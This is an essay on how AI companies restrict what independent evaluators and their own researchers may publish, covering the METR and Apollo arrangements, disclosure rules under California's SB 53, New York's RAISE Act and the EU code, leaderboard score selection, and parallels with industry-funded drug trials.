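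The negotiators discussed two further measures. The first was to bar evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. This would reduce leaks and do fairly little harm, though a small organisation might not have enough experts to staff two teams. The second was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. This could do more harm, because an engineer who wants to tell an evaluator about a safety problem may not do so in front of a colleague. The Forum's letter asks for candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

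Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all of its work, because evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. But with new firms, it kept a right to review and sign off reports while those firms learned how its models worked. New firms are also the least able to bargain. OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. OpenAI's account is hard to reconcile with METR's note from June, unless the company meant only its plans for embedded evaluators.

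### How the talks ended

Anthropic announced its terms on October 15, two days after the Reuters story. Six METR employees would work in its offices with access similar to its own staff's, and METR would publish the results. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stressed that the company could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Under these terms, METR could reach its own conclusions, but Anthropic could limit which confidential facts it used to support them.

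Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious people and some, such as details about computing and training, was commercially sensitive. Independent evaluators would instead see this information and give the public their assessment of it.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo's terms are the most detailed made public, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six of Apollo's staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence behind their conclusions, but it cannot ask for a cut just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. In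 *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls this right to describe its own working conditions "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the deal.

Apollo also accepted an unusual rule that it can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. If there are no logs, it needs OpenAI to confirm the story. OpenAI can decline, but Apollo can then say that it declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also makes poorly documented problems easier to keep out of the report.

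Mowshowitz was pleased with OpenAI's choice of evaluators but objected that they would get much less than the employee-like access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had pledged in September. The evaluators will get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. This also affects publication, because evaluators can't write about something they never saw, so a company that controls their access has less need to edit their reports.

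### When the evidence is also the secret

On November 5, METR published its first report under the new arrangement at Anthropic, about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In the report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

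Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their contents.

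Anthropic seems to have kept its promise, since Amodei had spoken of publishing key findings and METR did publish them. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about what it meant. Other experts, who couldn't examine that evidence, might have reached a different conclusion from METR's.

The half-price training method shows why better conduct by either side wouldn't solve this. Suppose an evaluator has to judge how dangerous a company's next model could be. The company plans to spend the same on training as last time, so an outsider would expect a modest improvement. The evaluator knows that the method will double the amount of training the money buys. That fact is central to the risk assessment, but it is also the company's most valuable secret, and even a hint that such a method exists would prompt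 rivals to look for it.

Trade secrets limit evaluators' reports most on questions about how fast AI is improving, because the answer depends on the methods companies are competing over. They are less of a problem for other subjects. An evaluator who tests whether a model will help someone make a poison may have to withhold the dangerous answers, but those are not usually trade secrets, and the evaluator can still publish the full failure rate.

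### Ways to limit the damage

The simplest remedy is for evaluators to state that the company made large cuts to their report. This places almost no burden on the company, and OpenAI says it already allows such statements. Readers then know to be more careful, but not whether the missing evidence would make the model look safer or more dangerous. The statement is more useful if evaluators also say which conclusions depend on what was cut, as METR did in November. It would lose its value if every report carried the same sentence.

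Another remedy is to show the full text to a trusted third party, who tells the public whether the cuts are fair. METR did this for Anthropic's risk reports. When METR writes the report, someone else would have to review the cuts, such as a government agency or a second evaluator. This would help most in cases like the one in November, where experts could reasonably disagree. But each extra reader increases the risk of a leak, and the public has to trust the third party's judgment as well as its independence. If the company picks the third party, it will presumably avoid anyone likely to object to its cuts.

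The Forum's letter proposes allowing redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. The company would also have limited time to request cuts, so it couldn't stall a report indefinitely. The fixed list would rule out cuts made purely to avoid embarrassment, but it would probably have preserved little of what was cut from METR's November report, because facts that could accelerate a rival's research are intellectual property by almost any definition.

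Evaluators can sometimes replace a secret with a vaguer statement. For example, instead of describing a method that halves the cost of training, they could write that the next model will have between one and a half and three times the effective training of the last one. Readers would get most of what they need to judge the risk. A rival would learn that the company had made progress, which it might have guessed, but not how.

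Redactions could also expire. If a training secret loses most of its commercial value within a year or so, the company could agree to release the redacted evidence then. The release would come too late to affect the decision about the model, but it would let other researchers check whether the evaluators had been right. Expecting that check would also give evaluators a reason to be careful.

None of these remedies is enough alone. For a report like November's, I would put the most weight on a second independent reader, because the other measures still leave the public relying on one interpretation of ambiguous evidence.

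### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the limits of a promise

The public also learns about a model's risks from reports that companies write themselves. Until recently, almost everything in these reports depended on voluntary promises. Google, for example, promised to report on its models when it and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 summit hosted by Britain and South Korea.

Sixty British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of a breach of trust over its late, six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Fortune reported. In the letter, which the campaign group PauseAI published, they complained that the card had no substantive detail on outside testing and that Google would not confirm whether Britain's AI Security Institute had taken part. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the Institute had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5. Google published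 a longer report in late June, about three months after the model's first release.

Google could defend itself because the promise set few firm requirements. It set no deadline, and Google had called the March release a preview. It did not specify how much detail a report needed. It also let companies leave out anything that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society, and each company could decide for itself what met those conditions.

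A company could also decide that a model didn't need a safety report. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 in 2025, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model, since OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many tests. Meta published a model card for Llama 4, but it had about as little detail as Google's.

Lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish its safety reports on a set timetable, and to name the outside testers. Laws have since addressed some of these requests.

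### What the law makes companies publish

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most strictly to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. By the time they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

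SB 53 would have closed some of the gaps in the Gemini case. The law generally treats a model as deployed once others can use it, so calling it a preview would be a poor excuse for publishing three weeks late. The law's computing threshold also leaves less room to argue that a model isn't at the frontier, although outsiders often don't know how much computing a company used. But the law requires only summaries and sets no minimum length, so a company could comply in six pages.

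A developer can redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but not merely to avoid embarrassment. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A lawyer who cut the only test that went badly might break that rule, though changing "dangers" to "risks" would hardly do so.

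The weakness is that the company first decides what counts as a trade secret, and no independent reader compares the two versions before publication. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but first needs some reason to suspect an improper redaction. Large developers also send summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use to the state. Neither these summaries nor companies' reports of serious safety incidents have to be public.

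New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 let companies redact what they published, but gave the attorney general access, on request, to a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's law, including on what large developers must publish. Companies must report incidents to New York within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

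The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign it agree to give the AI Office, the EU's regulator, a detailed report on safety and security for the most capable models. They can't redact the AI Office's copy unless national security law requires it. Signing is voluntary, but the duties the code explains come from the EU's AI Act, and companies that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way.

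The public gets much less information. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

| | 2024 summit promise | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
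| Deadline | None | By the time of deployment | Full report to the regulator generally by market launch |
| What companies can withhold from the public | Anything that raises risk, and commercial information if the harm of revealing it outweighs the benefit | Trade secrets, and details affecting cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal duties | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
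| Who has the full version | "Trusted actors" such as governments, where appropriate | The company, for five years | The AI Office |

California's rule gives the public more explanation of why a passage is missing from a company's disclosure, but the European rule lets a regulator, the AI Office, read the passage. The European rule therefore deals better with a secret method that halves costs, because the office can take the method into account without revealing it. This works only if the office has enough experts to understand what it receives and is willing to act on it. Combining the two rules would be better than either alone, and wouldn't require companies to publish any more secrets.

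These rules do little for outside evaluators. SB 53 requires a company to summarise how far evaluators were involved, but not to publish what they wrote. The EU code asks companies to include any available evaluators' reports in the file for the regulator, as long as this respects confidentiality agreements and leaves the evaluators in control of publication. Neither stops a company from insisting on a right to approve the public version. A law on independent audits could set the terms of publication for everyone. OpenAI backed an auditing bill in California in 2026, though Curi reports that it did so only at the last minute.

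## What review does to the published record

Readers see the papers a company publishes, but not the papers its reviewers refused, the original wording of sentences they softened, or the projects that researchers never began because they expected a refusal. When a company redacts a risk report under California's SB 53, it has to describe what kind of information it removed. No such rule applies to research papers. The few disputes that reporters have described in detail reveal little about how review affects a company's research as a whole.

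### Selection by result

Suppose a company's researchers finish 100 studies, 50 of them with results unfavourable to the company. Reviewers approve 90% of the favourable studies and 60% of the unfavourable ones, so 45 favourable and 30 unfavourable studies are published. Unfavourable studies then make up 40% of those published, compared with 50% of those finished. These numbers are illustrative, since outsiders don't know any company's real approval rates.

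All 75 published papers could be correct and the record would still be distorted, because the distortion comes only from which papers were published. Peer reviewers would not find it by checking each paper.

In terms of odds, meaning the number of unfavourable studies for each favourable one, the rule is:

published odds = true odds × (approval rate of unfavourable studies ÷ approval rate of favourable studies)

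In the example, the true odds are 1 and the ratio of approval rates is two thirds, so the published odds are two thirds (30 to 45). Readers know only the published odds, and many combinations of the other two numbers would produce them.

| True share unfavourable | Favourable studies approved | Unfavourable studies approved | Share unfavourable in print |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 90% | 40% |
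| 50% | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| 67% | 90% | 30% | 40% |

An even-handed company and one that buries most of its bad news can therefore have the same published record.

The example so far covers only refusals. If reviewers also soften 10 of the 30 unfavourable papers so much that readers take them as neutral, the visible share drops to 27%. Suppose also that researchers had earlier abandoned 20 other projects that would have produced unfavourable results. The true share would then be 70 out of 120, or 58%, and even the company's own review files would have no record of those 20 projects.

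Review can also hold back favorable results. A reviewer who protects trade secrets mostly withholds the best methods, because rivals have less use for a method that barely works. A company's papers may therefore understate both how risky its products are and how advanced its research is.

### When somebody else keeps the records

In at least one case, outsiders could count the results AI companies chose not to publish. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by users' votes between two models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that the site let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only their preferred version's score. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reported that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 this way before one release.

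In the 2025 study's simulations, testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered their own variants in the real arena and found that picking the best score helped even when the models were identical.

Equally good models can get different scores because of luck. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants, and each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten scores will be about 15 points too high on average. But variants of one model tend to do well or badly on the same questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the best score will be only about 5 points too high on average. To correct the score, an outsider would need to know how many variants the company tried and how alike they were, and companies normally keep both private.

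Many of the rankings meant little even without this problem. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* examined 394 gaps between neighbouring models on another site, the Open LLM Leaderboard, and found that only three were statistically significant on an ordinary test.

Choosing which score to publish is much simpler than reviewing a paper, but it has the same effect on readers. Outsiders could measure it here because the arena ran the tests and kept the results.

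### Counting company papers

Outsiders can count only the research papers that companies publish. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. With the help of a language model, they classified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. They also searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words connected with risky uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. The search matched 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. They concluded that companies severely neglect the risks of AI in everyday use, partly for commercial reasons.

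This gap comes almost entirely from two subjects. After adjusting for co-authors at other institutions, the companies had 17 papers on medicine and misinformation and the universities had 106. Without these papers, the share is about 3% in both groups. Universities have medical schools, so they would probably write more about medicine whether or not companies censor anybody. Companies devoted about twice as large a share of their papers to hallucinations, coding errors and other inaccuracies as universities did. Such errors are embarrassing, but a company has to fix them to sell its product.

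The number of copyright papers is even weaker evidence that review causes gaps in the published record. The search found only about three from the universities, which published more than twice as many papers overall and don't need a company lawyer's approval for most of them. It found about two from the companies, which would look suspicious on its own given how many AI developers face copyright lawsuits.

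DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, but output also fell notably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, where DeepMind's stricter publication rules didn't apply. Those rules can at most explain why DeepMind's output fell further.

Counts of safety papers depend heavily on which sources they include. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* had a language model read the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers accepted at three big conferences from 2019 to 2026, and found 2,328 about safety. Google DeepMind had authors on 107 of them, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. This count leaves out blog posts and preprints, where much safety research appears. Finke's *How much of AI labs' research is safety* counted publications listed on the companies' own websites and found that safety's share was falling at Anthropic. A reader then pointed out that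 the count had missed a separate Anthropic site, and listed more than a dozen safety posts from it.

Another reader objected that the companies publish little of their work on making frontier language models more capable, so safety's share of publications is a poor measure of its share of the research. Suppose a company writes 20 papers on safety and 80 on capabilities. If its reviewers block 60 of the capabilities papers, safety's share of its publications rises from 20% to 50%, although the amount of safety research hasn't changed.

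Withholding papers can also distort measures of openness. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* found that the share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, but companies can raise such a figure just by not publishing the papers whose code they want to keep private.

### Companies are disclosing less about their models

The evidence of growing secrecy is stronger for the documents companies publish about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025.

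Much of that fall may come from changes in the index. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and some of the others became stricter. The index also added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. Every company prepared its own report in 2024, but only 7 of the 13 did in 2025. The reports that the index's team prepared instead scored about half as high on average.

Comparing the same companies across editions is more informative. Of the nine in both, seven scored lower in 2025. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while IBM rose from 64 to 95. The most convincing evidence comes from companies that stopped answering a question they had answered before. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave the size of its training data. Neither repeated its disclosure in 2025, although both prepared their own reports and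 so were directly invited to answer. Presumably someone at each company decided against it, or at least didn't get permission.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers had issued with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders, on their coverage of seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. Scores ranged from 0 (no mention) to 3 (a detailed evaluation). The developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. The comparison is a bit unfair to developers, because the team found the outside studies by searching for each subject but scored developers on all seven. More worryingly, developers' reporting on environmental costs declined sharply after the third quarter of 2023, and Meta went from detailed evaluations of bias to vague mentions.

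The team also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One explained the lack of environmental reporting by saying that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Publication review can't block results from evaluations that were never run. The interviews are better evidence of motives than any count of papers, though ten anonymous interviews can't establish how common those motives are.

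### Why a change in topics doesn't prove much

A company may publish less on a subject because internal reviewers block papers, but also because the people who worked on it have left or moved to a product team, the subject has gone out of fashion, or the work now appears in blog posts. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) found that, among about 49,800 papers at ten conferences, the share acknowledging industry funding fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. It warns that companies may be publishing elsewhere.

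Research on social media suggests that topics can shift without any review. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the social media research in top journals had disclosable ties to industry, such as earlier funding or jobs, and that most of these ties were not disclosed. Research with such ties tended to focus less on the effects of platform-wide features. A scientist who took a company's grant years ago usually doesn't need its permission to publish. They may avoid a subject because they want another grant, or they may have received the first one because they were never interested in that subject.

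A better test would use the rule change of June 2020, when Google began reviewing papers on a list of sensitive topics. Researchers could count Google's papers on those topics before and after that date, and compare the trend with its papers on other topics and with university papers on the same topics. If only Google's papers on the listed topics fell in number, review would be the most likely cause. The count would still miss papers that came out in a softened form.

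### Drug trials as a comparison

Medical researchers have studied similar problems for about 25 years. Drug companies pay for many trials of their own products and hire university doctors to run them. *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* found that 91% of the fully industry-sponsored trials in its sample limited the investigators' right to publish. Typically the sponsor could review a draft, require a waiting period or delay publication. In 31% of the trials, investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments. None of the consent forms told patients about these limits.

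Sponsors also take part in the research long before a draft exists. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet*. Only one trial had academic authors enter the data without the sponsor or a contractor taking part.

Industry-funded trials tend to favour the sponsor's product. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* summarises a review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. The review covered 48 papers comparing trials by sponsor, and found that industry-sponsored trials were more likely to report that a treatment worked and less likely to find harms. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that a 2017 update, which covered 75 studies and more than 8,000 trials, had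 similar results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of the most-cited trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's product, compared with about 80% of those with mixed funding.

Control over publication is only one possible reason. A company may pay only for trials of drugs that already look promising, or compare its drug with a weak alternative. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* cites more direct evidence. Industry-sponsored trials are less likely to be published than others, publication can depend on the direction of the results, and journal articles sometimes differ from the reports that regulators received. The regulators, like Chatbot Arena, held records that the company couldn't quietly remove.

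The comparison applies best to studies of finished AI products, such as whether a chatbot helps pupils learn or a coding assistant saves time. In these studies, too, the company pays for the research, owns the data, reviews the draft and sells the product. OpenAI's economic research is similar. I expect published company studies of this kind to favour the product, though nobody has measured by how much.

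The comparison with drug trials doesn't fit papers about new methods well. A trial's result is usually fairly clearly good or bad for its sponsor, but a method that halves training costs is excellent news for an AI company and might still never be published. The company can often cite trade secrets as its reason for withholding the paper. A drug sponsor can't easily do the same, because a patent usually protects the drug and rivals can't learn how to make it from the trial's results.

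Testing a drug independently takes years and many patients, while anyone can test a released chatbot in an afternoon. An AI company therefore can't hide a chatbot's faults as well as a drug company can hide a side effect, unless the model is unreleased or the fault is visible only in the company's own usage data.

Drug companies generally have to register trials before starting them, so outsiders can look for the ones that were never published. AI companies don't have to register their experiments, and a team can run hundreds in a week and write up only the best. The figures from medicine are a reason to suspect bias in AI companies' papers, but they can't be used to estimate its size.

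### Telling the three purposes apart

Even if outsiders could show that review removes certain papers, they would still have to work out why. A company might be protecting the public, its trade secrets or its reputation, and its behavior should differ in four ways depending on the motive.

| | Protecting the public | Protecting trade secrets | Protecting reputation and legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
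| Who can block a paper | Experts on the hazard, such as biosecurity specialists | Research and product managers, patent lawyers | Publicists, policy staff, litigation lawyers |
| What they cut | Steps that would help someone cause harm | Methods, data sources, amounts of computing | Bad results, product names, legal admissions |
| How long they hold a paper | Until a defence is ready, or permanently if none is possible | Until rivals catch up or a product launches | Until a lawsuit or launch is over, or permanently |
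| Who may read the full text | Vetted outsiders, including rivals who can help with the defence | Regulators and auditors bound to secrecy, but no rivals | As few people as possible, especially not regulators |

In a paper on how to get past chatbots' safety filters, a reviewer worried about criminals would remove the list of wordings that get past the filters but leave in how often the filters fail. A reviewer worried about headlines would want to remove the failure rate, especially for the company's own chatbot, and might not care about the list.

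The last row is often the most useful. A regulator that keeps secrets properly poses little of the danger that a criminal or competitor would. If a company won't show a paper to that regulator, it is probably worried about what the regulator would do, though it may just be afraid of leaks.

The predictions are the same in some important cases. If researchers find a serious flaw in their own company's model, the company has reason to stay silent until engineers have fixed it, whether it is being cautious or avoiding embarrassment. The predictions differ only after the fix, when a company that was just being cautious can publish. Safety and commercial interests can both be reasons to vet academics and turn away businesses, as with AlphaFold 3. Details of training data may be both a trade secret and evidence in a copyright case.

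For the transparency index, Wan and colleagues asked Google how much computing power had gone into its model. Google replied that exact figures could reveal its approach to competitors and could also help "bad actors" work out how the model was built. Either concern would be a reason to withhold the same figures. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said it withheld information to protect its competitive advantage and intellectual property, and did not mention danger.

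Knowing who can block a paper doesn't help much when one committee checks for everything. A company that knew about this test could also appoint a biosecurity expert and let the publicist make the decisions. A better test is to look at many papers, especially those where protecting the public conflicts with protecting the company's image. Evidence that a company's model is very good at breaking into computers is dangerous but flattering, while evidence that its chatbot gives worse answers in Persian is harmless but embarrassing. A company that protects the public would withhold the details of the first and publish the second. If it regularly does the opposite with such findings, safety is not its main concern.

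### Figures that would settle more

The easiest improvement would be for companies to publish yearly counts of the papers that reviewers received, approved, changed, delayed and refused, with reasons. Google has said how many papers on responsible AI it published, but not how many it turned down. Companies would also need to count favourable and unfavourable studies separately. In the example with 100 studies, the company could truthfully report that it approved 75% without revealing that it refused 10% of favourable studies and 40% of unfavourable ones.

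Someone would have to decide which studies count as unfavourable, preferably before the reviewers decide which to approve. Small companies would also need several years of data. If a company approved 9 of 10 favourable studies and 6 of 10 unfavourable ones, the difference could easily be chance. A large difference could also have an innocent explanation, for example if the unfavourable studies were less careful.

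A company could test whether its reviewers are harder on unfavorable results by giving some of them a draft in which its model does worse than a rival's, and giving others the same draft with the model names swapped. If reviewers demanded more changes to the first version, the quality of the research couldn't be the reason. The test would take few resources, although the company would need believable drafts and reviewers who hadn't heard about it.

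Companies could also register studies before they know the results. Researchers would record their question, their method and what they planned to measure, and an outside body would keep the entry. Outsiders could then see if a registered study was never published. Companies couldn't realistically register every experiment, but registering planned tests of a product's safety or its effects on users seems practical. Some titles would give away secrets, so the registry could keep those entries sealed for a year or two. For leaderboards, companies would only need to register how many variants they tested.

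Registration doesn't show why a study disappeared. To find out, an outside auditor would need to see the review log, including refused drafts, reviewers' comments and successive versions of each paper. The auditor could check a random sample and publish only totals, such as how many refusals on safety grounds involved a real hazard. METR has already judged whether Anthropic's cuts to risk reports were reasonable, so a company can let an outsider do this kind of work without publishing its secrets. Reviewers who knew that an auditor would read their comments might make their objections by phone instead, so the company would also have to require a written reason for every refusal.

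Even a perfect log would miss the projects that nobody began. An auditor could ask researchers confidentially which subjects they had avoided in the past year and why. Their answers would be subjective, and some researchers would blame review for ideas they would have dropped anyway. But if several researchers named the same subject, the auditor could ask the company whether it would approve a study of it, and publish the answer.
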